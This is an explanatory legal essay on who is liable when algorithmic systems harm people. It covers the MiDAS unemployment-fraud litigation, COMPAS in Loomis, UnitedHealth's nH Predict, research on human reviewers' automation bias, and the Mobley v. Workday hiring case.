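MiDAS is best known for the claim that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were false. A later review covered 22,427 of its automatic findings. MiDAS made many more than that, although Crawford and Schultz write that it made over 22,000 findings with a 93 per cent error rate. Batchelder attributes the review to the Auditor General and adds that the 93 per cent figure has since been questioned.

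If the figure is right, about 20,900 of the reviewed findings were false. According to the state's own evidence, MiDAS was involved in 67,740 fraud findings, so 31 per cent of the total would have been false even if every unreviewed finding was correct. The plaintiffs argued that at least half were false, or about 33,900. In 2022 MIRS News, which covers Michigan politics, reported that the state acknowledged wrongly accusing upwards of 40,000 residents. That would be about 59 per cent of the findings, assuming one finding per person.

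The 93 per cent error rate therefore shouldn't be applied to all 67,740 cases. That total includes cases in which MiDAS was only "involved", and the decisions in those may well have been more accurate than the fully automatic ones. An error rate somewhat above half seems the better estimate for the whole group.

### Suing the companies

Patti Jo Cahoo checked her credit report before filing for bankruptcy and discovered that the state claimed she owed it $34,475. In 2017 she and four others sued state employees and three companies. FAST Enterprises had contracted to design and maintain MiDAS. SAS Institute, which also scored Houston's teachers, supplied fraud detection software whose results fed into MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, ran the office that managed the project.

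In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, the companies asked Judge David Lawson of the Eastern District of Michigan to dismiss the case, partly because the plaintiffs had not sued the State of Michigan. This argument would have required the plaintiffs to sue the state, which was immune from a federal suit for damages. Lawson rejected it in March 2018. He reasoned that the plaintiffs wanted money for past harm, and that he could decide whether the companies owed it without the state as a party.

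At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. On that basis, Lawson held that CSG and SAS could be state actors. FAST did not dispute that it was one. SAS said it was only an independent contractor supplying software, but its contract also required it to test the software, repair defects and maintain the system under the direction of state project managers. CSG's contract made it responsible for "utilizing and mentoring" state employees.

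Lawson wrote that the public function test "plays no role here", but his first reason for treating CSG as a state actor was that only states administer unemployment benefits. The closeness between the companies and the agency seems to have been decisive. The decision therefore supports a claim of joint participation more strongly than it supports the comparison with prison doctors, which depends on public function.

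The plaintiffs had also brought ordinary tort claims, which Lawson dismissed. He accepted that benefit claimants were the obvious victims of a defective fraud detector, but he agreed with the companies that Michigan's negligence and product liability law did not let them recover their financial losses, or damages for distress without a physical injury. Their warranty claims failed because they had not bought the software and nobody had promised them anything about it. That left only their constitutional claims against the companies, which is why Crawford and Schultz cite *Cahoo* as an example of the gap they want to close.

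CSG then claimed qualified immunity in case it was a state actor, but Lawson rejected the claim. The immunity exists partly so that fear of lawsuits doesn't make officials timid or deter people from public service. He thought competition for contracts would keep a company from being too timid. CSG had also bargained with the agency on an equal footing, and could have bought insurance or asked for an indemnity. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view of guards at a privately run prison in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997). A company in CSG's position can therefore have the government's duties without the immunity available to government employees.

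Federal contractors have a different protection under *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), which held that a contractor is not liable for doing what the federal government lawfully authorised and told it to do. The GEO Group, which runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado, relied on this rule when detainees sued over forced and underpaid work. In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the rule is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. A contractor that loses the argument before trial therefore cannot appeal immediately, although an official denied qualified immunity often can. The detainees did not bring constitutional claims, and the MiDAS companies worked for a state. But the ruling would matter to an AI vendor that says it built exactly what a federal agency ordered, because it might have to go through a whole trial before an appeals court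 considered that defence.

The MiDAS companies made much the same defence after the evidence had been gathered. CSG pointed to testimony that the agency alone had decided the rules MiDAS applied, and that CSG had managed only the process. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (E.D. Mich. 2022), Judge Lawson still found CSG entwined with the state. CSG's employees worked in the same place as the agency's, used state email addresses and led teams that included staff from both. He left a jury to decide whether FAST had helped to write the defective forms. SAS was no longer a defendant.

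Under this approach, a vendor that works side by side with an agency is likely to become a state actor, while one that works separately and discloses little is not, even though its customer will understand the product much less. A vendor worried about *Cahoo* could therefore reduce its risk by moving its staff out of the agency's offices and explaining less. Crawford and Schultz think the joint participation test could have reached SAS in Houston as well, yet they also describe SAS as having built, trained, housed and maintained the software there entirely by itself.

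No jury heard the claims against FAST and CSG. The four remaining plaintiffs dropped their suit in January 2024, according to *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024). InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that they received $180,000, an average of $45,000 each. Lawyers for both companies said the plaintiffs had settled because they were clearly going to lose, and FAST said they had conceded that it was not responsible for any of the harm. Companies often say such things when they settle, but $180,000 is also a modest amount to pay to end seven years of litigation. No appeals court appears to have reviewed Lawson's conclusion that the companies were state actors, and it does not bind other judges.

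### Suing the supervisors

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs hoped to represent everyone MiDAS had wrongly accused. In 2020, Lawson refused to let the case proceed as a class action, because whether a person had received fair notice depended on what had happened to that person's letters. Some had gone to old addresses, some had been returned, and some had never left the agency. This variety helped the defendants, because each victim had to prove slightly different facts. Suzette Heathcote, another accused claimant, tried to join the case and revive the class action, but the courts held that she had waited too long.

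Two agency supervisors were still defendants by then, along with the companies. Sharon Moffett-Massey had become the agency's director in April 2014, six months after MiDAS went into use. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director, headed the group that dealt with policies and procedures. Under section 1983, supervisors are not liable merely because their staff violated someone's rights. They are liable only if they did something that they knew, or should have known, would lead others to violate someone's rights, or if they abandoned their duties despite knowing that their department had broken down. Ignorance can therefore be a defence, though not if a reasonable supervisor would have known.

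Moffett-Massey admitted knowing about the forms, the rules and the automatic findings, but denied approving the forms, which carried her name under the words "authorized by". Geskey had repeatedly advised against letting questionnaire answers determine fraud, but when the Department of Labor objected to automatic findings, he drafted the agency's letter defending them. He said others had written the forms. Batchelder compared Moffett-Massey to Sergeant Schultz, the prison-camp guard in an old television comedy who always insists he knows nothing, and thought a jury should decide whether to believe her testimony.

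In 2019 the Sixth Circuit refused to dismiss the case, saying that any reasonable official would have known it was unlawful to cut off benefits and seize money without a hearing. In 2023, after the evidence had been gathered, it granted both supervisors qualified immunity by two votes to one, so the claims against them never reached a jury. None of the four remaining plaintiffs had been receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. The state took their money months or years later, after sending them letters that offered an appeal. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate in that situation.

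The judges differed over when the state had deprived the plaintiffs of their property. Sutton thought it happened when the state collected the money, so the letters counted as advance notice. Batchelder thought it happened when MiDAS found the plaintiffs guilty and imposed the debt, so only the questionnaire had come beforehand. Her view better fits what happened to people, because a $34,000 debt on a credit report does damage long before anyone collects it. But it did not defeat the supervisors' immunity, because two of the three judges thought earlier cases had left the question open.

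Sutton agreed that it made no sense to let a computer program find fraud, which requires judging what a person intended, or to average people's income across weeks when they had earned nothing. But he wrote that the court would have ruled the same way if employees had done all the work by hand: "Technology has nothing to do with it". By that reasoning, an official who understood MiDAS perfectly would have had the same immunity as one who had never read the questionnaire.

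The majority also chose not to decide whether the questionnaires and letters were unconstitutional. Judges may avoid that hard question when they grant qualified immunity, but the next official who uses a similar form can then truthfully say that no court has clearly ruled against it.

### Suing the state

The largest payment came from the state, in a separate case that did not depend on federal law. Grant Bauserman had received unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December the agency said he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He protested in time through its website, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued in Michigan's Court of Claims, relying on the due process clause of the state constitution. Three weeks later, in September 2015, the agency accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned his money.

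The state argued that Bauserman could not claim damages because other remedies were available. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that people can claim damages from the state for violating the Michigan constitution, unless the constitution assigns enforcement of that right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied. The state can also be liable for its agents' actions whether or not they were following an official policy, so a victim doesn't need to find one supervisor who knew enough to be personally at fault.

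Justice David Viviano argued in dissent that only the legislature can create a right to damages. Judges elsewhere might well agree with him, since state courts are divided on the question. The majority decided only that Bauserman could sue for damages, without ruling that the state had violated his rights.

The date of the deprivation mattered in Bauserman's case too, because claimants had only six months to act. In an earlier ruling in the case, in 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the harm occurred when the state took people's money, not when it first accused them. That made Bauserman's claim timely. Four years later, the Sixth Circuit put the deprivation at the same point, but there the timing defeated Cahoo's claim against the supervisors.

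In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million. Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, called this "fair compensation" for people "falsely accused by their government" (Michigan Attorney General, 2022). A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). The sum was more than a hundred times what the plaintiffs in *Cahoo* got from settling with the companies.

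More than 3,000 people were to share the settlement, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported, which comes to less than $6,700 each on average before legal fees. They made up under a tenth of the roughly 40,000 people the state acknowledged wrongly accusing. The settlement excluded people whose money the state first took before a cut-off date, as Michigan Public (2022) explained. One woman who came to the approval hearing to object turned out to be ineligible. The judge apologised to her and said he could do nothing, according to MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*.

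## Advisory scores and the person who signs the decision

In Michigan, the MiDAS system issued fraud accusations without any employee taking part. Many organisations that use scoring systems keep a person in the process instead. The vendor calls the score advice, and the deployer responds to complaints by saying that a caseworker, doctor or judge made the decision. That person may have relied on the score with no way to examine it. All three accounts can be true, which leaves the applicant with a signed decision that nobody can fully explain.

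### Eric Loomis's sentence

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe made to estimate how likely people are to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales.

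The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. The sentences totaled 11 years, including six in confinement.

Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because Northpointe kept its method secret and he could not check whether his scores were accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) wrote that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report and use other facts to argue that the scores were wrong. This opportunity was limited, because he could have shown that he had only 11 arrests rather than the 12 listed, but not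 how the error affected his score.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting the conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone could live safely in the community. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determining factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must list these limits and warn the judge that:

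- Northpointe's trade secrets have prevented disclosure of how the tool weighs its factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

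A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful with a score of eight out of ten, but not whether to treat it as a six or ignore it. The judge who sentenced Loomis had not seen most of the warnings. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had given the scores "little or no weight", and he said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without them.

He may well have been right. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had never mentioned COMPAS. But this reasoning makes it very hard for any defendant to challenge a score. The best evidence of whether the score mattered is the judge's account, which he gives after sentencing, when a different answer might undo the sentence. If he lists enough other reasons, no one, including the judge, has to understand the tool. Houston's teachers could not check their scores either,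 but their claim was strong enough for a trial because the district had made the scores a basis for dismissal.

Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that is hard to enforce. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from Northpointe. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an account of the case by the vendor, equivant, describes COMPAS as an aid to judges.

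A defence lawyer in Washington, D.C. had more success by attacking the science behind a score. *Should We Be Afraid of AI in the Criminal-Justice System?* (Thompson, 2019, in The Atlantic) describes a young defendant whose prosecutors had agreed to probation, then asked for detention after a last-minute report rated him a high risk. The city's courts had used the assessment for more than a decade, but his lawyer, Rachel Cicurel, found that its only validation in the previous 20 years was an unpublished student thesis, and the judge threw the assessment out.

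Loomis had also argued that COMPAS would fail the test for admitting scientific evidence at trial. Bradley did not consider the argument, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. So the two cases differ partly because the D.C. judge was willing to ask whether the assessment worked. His decision protected one defendant and did not stop other judges from using similar tools.

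### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to his estate, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing-home care while he still needed it, and his family paid until he died the next year. In November 2023 the estate and other customers sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

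The complaint alleges that naviHealth set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of nH Predict's estimate, and disciplined or dismissed employees who missed it. For an estimate of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had practically no discretion, though they would have had more if it applied to an average across many patients. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

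The plaintiffs also allege that patients who appeal win more than 90 per cent of the time, and that only about 0.2 per cent appeal. The 90 per cent figure can't be used as the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If so few appeal, though, the appeals process corrects very few mistakes, whatever the true error rate is.

In February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*), Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, so he saw the question as whether the company had kept that promise.

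This makes the lawsuit quite different from *Loomis*. The plaintiffs have to show that nH Predict replaced the people UnitedHealth had promised would make the decisions. They do not have to show that it is inaccurate or that UnitedHealth understood it. Deployers usually defend themselves by saying that a person makes the decision, but a deployer that tells its customers this may be contractually obliged to have a person decide.

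The plaintiffs therefore need evidence about the staff more than about the software. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the employees who recommend how much care patients get. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and documents showing whether the designers meant the program to replace doctors' decisions. It does not have to produce the source code or the underlying data. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company could also have tightened its policies in other ways at the same time.

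By the summer of 2026 the parties were arguing about damages. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) explains one theory, that customers overpaid for policies that were worth less without the promised review. UnitedHealth wanted to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It said it had not understood the plaintiffs' theory well enough to raise this defence earlier. On 1 September the court allowed UnitedHealth to raise the defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). No court appears to have decided since then whether the case can proceed as a class action, or whether nH Predict replaced anyone's judgment.

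### The moral crumple zone

If the allegations about targets are true, naviHealth employees had little control over their recommendations to end patients' care, yet would appear responsible for them. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

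*Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (Htin, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology online Digest) describes a more recent example. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to classify her correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

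Htin regards the driver's distraction as a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely needs intervention. This explains her lapse but is a weak excuse for it, because watching the road was her job. But Uber designed that job and could have foreseen that some drivers would stop paying attention.

Ben Green extended the criticism to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies also give agencies and vendors a reason to use flawed algorithms and someone else to blame when the algorithms fail. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public would then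 have a say in whether to approve the algorithm.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed the cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice throughout, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent. If the faulty cases account for the whole gap, the errors lowered the second group's scores on those cases by an average of about 23 percentage points.

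Wilson and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI system. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the system favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were not professional recruiters, and they made no real hiring decisions. Still, an employer could not safely assume that a human reviewer would correct for bias in its hiring tool.

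Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. In an earlier study of mammograms, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists suggestions supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly, and the most experienced about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent.

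Reviewers do sometimes notice a wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool that had shown some call workers the wrong score. It found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records. The finding makes Green's conclusion look slightly too broad, but it also supports his demand for evidence, because a deployer cannot tell in advance whether its own reviewers will resemble the call workers or the radiologists.

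### What a reviewer needs

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for an error only if she had a realistic chance of catching and correcting it, and she often lacks the time. Suppose a county caseworker must approve 40 home-care scores in an eight-hour day, and checking one properly takes 45 minutes. If she checks ten, she has half an hour left for the other 30, or one minute each. If one score in ten is wrong, she will see about four bad scores a day, properly check only one of them, and probably approve the other three.

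She also needs information besides the score. The call workers in Allegheny County had some, but a reviewer who sees only a number has nothing to compare it with. For tools that detect what people can't, Htin raises the same difficulty as Selbst and adds that a doctor's burden of checking, the B in Hand's formula, approaches infinity. The hospital has to check those tools instead.

The reviewer needs the authority to change the result, and she must be able to use it without being penalized, even in small ways such as extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions and required some of them to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. The extra work made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A county that wants reasons for overrides, perhaps because it worries about caseworkers' own prejudices, could also ask for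 reasons when they accept a score, so that agreeing takes as much effort as disagreeing.

Deployers can count overrides to check whether these conditions exist. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with tools such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases. If each case had a one in ten chance of an override, the chance of none in 100 cases would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A department that found none would have good reason to suspect that its staff were not using their judgment, though it would still need to find out why.

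Htin and Rick Wagner, a Colorado trial lawyer, both think the organisation should be responsible when these conditions are missing, but they focus on different failures. Htin is mainly concerned with whether people can provide the oversight that laws such as the EU's AI Act require. On this view, a deployer should be considered negligent if it puts someone in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around human limits. For example, a court system might have judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. Hospitals would train staff on how their tools fail as well as how they work.

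Wagner, in Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), focuses more on whether the organisation lets people use the abilities they have. He distinguishes assistance, where someone understands a tool's limits and can override it, from substitution, where the tool effectively decides. Substitution rarely appears in a written policy and usually develops through heavy caseloads, efficiency targets and practices that make disagreement slow or bad for a career. In his hypothetical, an insurer calls its tool advisory but delays or denies every flagged claim unless an adjuster documents why the tool should be ignored.

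Wagner believes ordinary negligence law already covers this. Insurers said the same things about Colossus, a 1990s program that recommended settlements for injury claims. Wagner writes that courts and regulators looked at whether adjusters kept any meaningful discretion and treated the software as part of the insurer's own conduct. Htin wants courts to go further and presume a developer was negligent when its system causes harm that nobody can explain, unless the developer can show it followed a recognised safety standard.

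Wagner's approach is easier for a court to adopt because it needs no new duty, and the documents the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce are the kind that would show substitution. But it covers only organisations that discouraged disagreement. A hospital could give its radiologists plenty of time and complete freedom to disagree with the tool, and many might still follow a wrong suggestion. Htin's proposal would cover that hospital if the hospital had never tested whether its radiologists could catch the tool's mistakes.

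### A judge accused of leaving the decision to AI

Judges have the authority to ignore any score or draft, but they miss errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi withdrew opinions containing made-up citations. An intern and a law clerk had used generative AI, and the judges had not caught the mistakes. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, quoting a senator, warned that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

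T. Matthew Phillips sued Nevada judge Mari Parlade in federal court, alleging that Parlade had let AI decide motions in his divorce case. Parlade had denied five of his motions as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules required. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Phillips said the required words were there but not in capital letters. He took this as proof that software, not Parlade, had read the motions. He argued that judges lose their immunity from lawsuits when they delegate the whole decision to a machine.

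Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade* on 12 August 2026. Judges have absolute immunity from damages even when they act maliciously or exceed their authority, unless the act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction. Navarro held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so the immunity applied even if Parlade had relied "wholly" on AI. On this reasoning, the immunity depends on the kind of act the judge performed, regardless of how much thought went into it.

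The evidence against Parlade was thin. A clerk could miss a lower-case heading as easily as a program could, and Berman (2026) points out in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* that no fact in the ruling supports the claim that she used AI. Phillips was also a poor plaintiff for a test case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) lists this as at least his tenth federal case over alleged misconduct connected with state court, and he had won none.

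Navarro did not decide whether a judge may leave a ruling to AI. Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial* (2026) notes that litigants can still raise the objection in a state appeal or a disciplinary complaint. An appeal might get them a new decision, but they would first need a way to find out how the judge made the original one.

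## Treating the vendor as its customers' agent

When software rejects applicants before a recruiter reads their applications, the employer cannot easily say a person made the decision. The vendor usually says it made no decision either, because it only supplied a tool. In a federal case in California, job applicants are arguing that a vendor in this position is the employer's agent.

### When an agent answers for itself

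An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and subject to the principal's control. The law often holds the principal responsible for what the agent does. If a company's sales representative lies to a customer, the company can owe the customer money even if its directors knew nothing about the lie. An employer that has an agent screen job applicants therefore gains little by saying it didn't know how the agent did it.

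American employment discrimination laws mostly impose duties on employers, and a software vendor is not the employer that rejected its customers' applicants. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race and sex, among other things), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A vendor that qualifies as an agent therefore counts as an employer under these laws, so an applicant can sue it directly, and the company that was hiring remains liable too.

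Courts used this idea long before AI. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance and Annuity Association* (1982), an outside administrator calculated pensions using mortality tables that resulted in higher payments for men than for women. A federal appeals court held the administrator liable because the employer had delegated responsibility for benefits to it.

### Discrimination without intent

Job applicants can allege intentional discrimination, which lawyers call disparate treatment, or they can bring a disparate impact claim, as tenants can under the Fair Housing Act. The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or test scores for jobs that people without them did well, and the requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements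 lawful.

Suppose a screening tool advances 300 of 1,000 white applicants (30 per cent) and 90 of 500 Black applicants (18 per cent). Black applicants then advance at 60 per cent of the white rate, and US agencies have long treated a ratio below 80 per cent as a rough sign of adverse impact. The applicants must also identify the practice responsible and show that it caused the gap. The claim then proceeds much as it does under the reinstated housing rule, except that a Title VII defendant must prove that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Age claims are harder to win because a defendant can rely on any reasonable factor other than age.

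As in housing, ignorance of the effect is no defence to a disparate impact claim, but the remedies are smaller. Under Title VII, a court can order back pay and changes to the practice, but it can award damages for distress or punitive damages only for intentional discrimination.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. One was a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

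Workday replied that the discrimination laws did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her July 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. She had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, and on those allegations employers had delegated a traditional hiring function to Workday, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She reasoned that it did not matter that software did the work, because otherwise the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that calculated the same unequal pensions.

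She also said that a spreadsheet's maker would not be the agent of an employer who used the spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40, because the program plays no part in the hiring decision. An email provider that delivered the rejections would not be an agent either.

At the hearing, Lin had put a hypothetical to Workday's lawyer. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it have no idea. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what the tool was doing to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not covered either, Lin wrote, apparently no one would be liable for the intentional discrimination. She thought Congress had filled this gap by including agents. Even then, applicants could still bring a disparate impact claim against the employers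 who didn't know. But that would leave out the only party that meant to discriminate, and the applicants would lose the larger damages available for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but in that region's federal courts, knowing that a policy hurts a group is not the same as intending to hurt it. Lin also dismissed his claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

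Appeals courts in two other regions have held that the age discrimination law does not allow job applicants, as opposed to employees, to bring disparate impact claims. Lin disagreed with them. In March 2026, Workday asked for permission to take this question to the appeals court immediately, but the case has stayed with her. If a higher court sides with Workday, the age claim could fail regardless of how the tools work.

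### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people must opt into. Mobley only had to clear a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that this ruling is the first of two steps, and that a court examines the collective more closely after the parties exchange evidence.

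Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently between employers, for instance if a tool had trained itself on each customer's workforce. Lin held that the applicants still shared an injury because they had been "denied the right to compete on equal footing" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

The spreadsheet comparison determined who belongs to the collective. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, it covers only applicants whom Workday's own AI features processed because the employer had turned those features on. It excludes anyone screened out only by an employer's own criteria. In July 2025 Lin added features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before, to those the collective covers.

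Workday had disclosed that its platform processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That figure counts each application separately, so someone like Mobley appears in it more than 100 times. By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the collective.

### Evidence in separate hands

To prove their case, the applicants need to compare how older and younger people, or Black and white people, fared when the AI features were on. The records of individual applications belong to Workday's customers. A party to a federal lawsuit has to produce only what is in its possession, custody or control, and on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler found that Workday did not control these records because it had no right to obtain them on demand. The records are stored on Workday's servers, so Lin asked for further review of whether Workday possessed them. Strydom writes that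 in July the court held it did not, because each customer's data is in a separate, password-protected account that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing.

The applicants can still demand the records from the employers, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some employers the applicants approached told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to resolve this.

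The applicants caused some of the trouble themselves. In January 2026 Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) notes that the lawyers had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 and had not demanded records from any of them.

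Beeler's May ruling also kept the results of Workday's bias tests secret. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but usually not the underlying facts. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that Beeler treated the test data as more than facts because Workday's lawyers had selected it, so handing it over might reveal their thinking. Beeler also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by saying in a published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias.

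| Evidence | Who has it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| List of Workday's customers | Workday | Workday produced it in October 2025 |
| Applicants' records | The employers, in accounts on Workday's servers | The court refused to make Workday produce them |
| Results of bias tests | Workday | Privileged |
| Reports on the make-up of Workday's own workforce | Workday | The court ordered Workday to produce them |

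Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the workforce reports could be relevant to what it knew about demographic gaps. But they cover only one company's employees, so they provide little information about people who never got an interview at other companies.

There is a reasonable argument for the privilege. A company that expects its test results to become evidence against it may decide not to test. Privilege weakens this incentive, which Reed and colleagues described, and Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. But Workday shared its results only with the people who needed them for legal advice, so the tests cannot reassure an employer deciding whether to switch on a feature. As Strydom points out, an employer that wants to show its screening is fair will need its own evidence.

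Workday relies on this division in its latest filings. On 10 November 2026 it opposed the applicants' request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability, and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is "no evidence" its AI scored the overwhelming majority of people who joined the collective. Workday also says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contains no ages. Both points may be correct, but the employers hold the records that would show who was scored.

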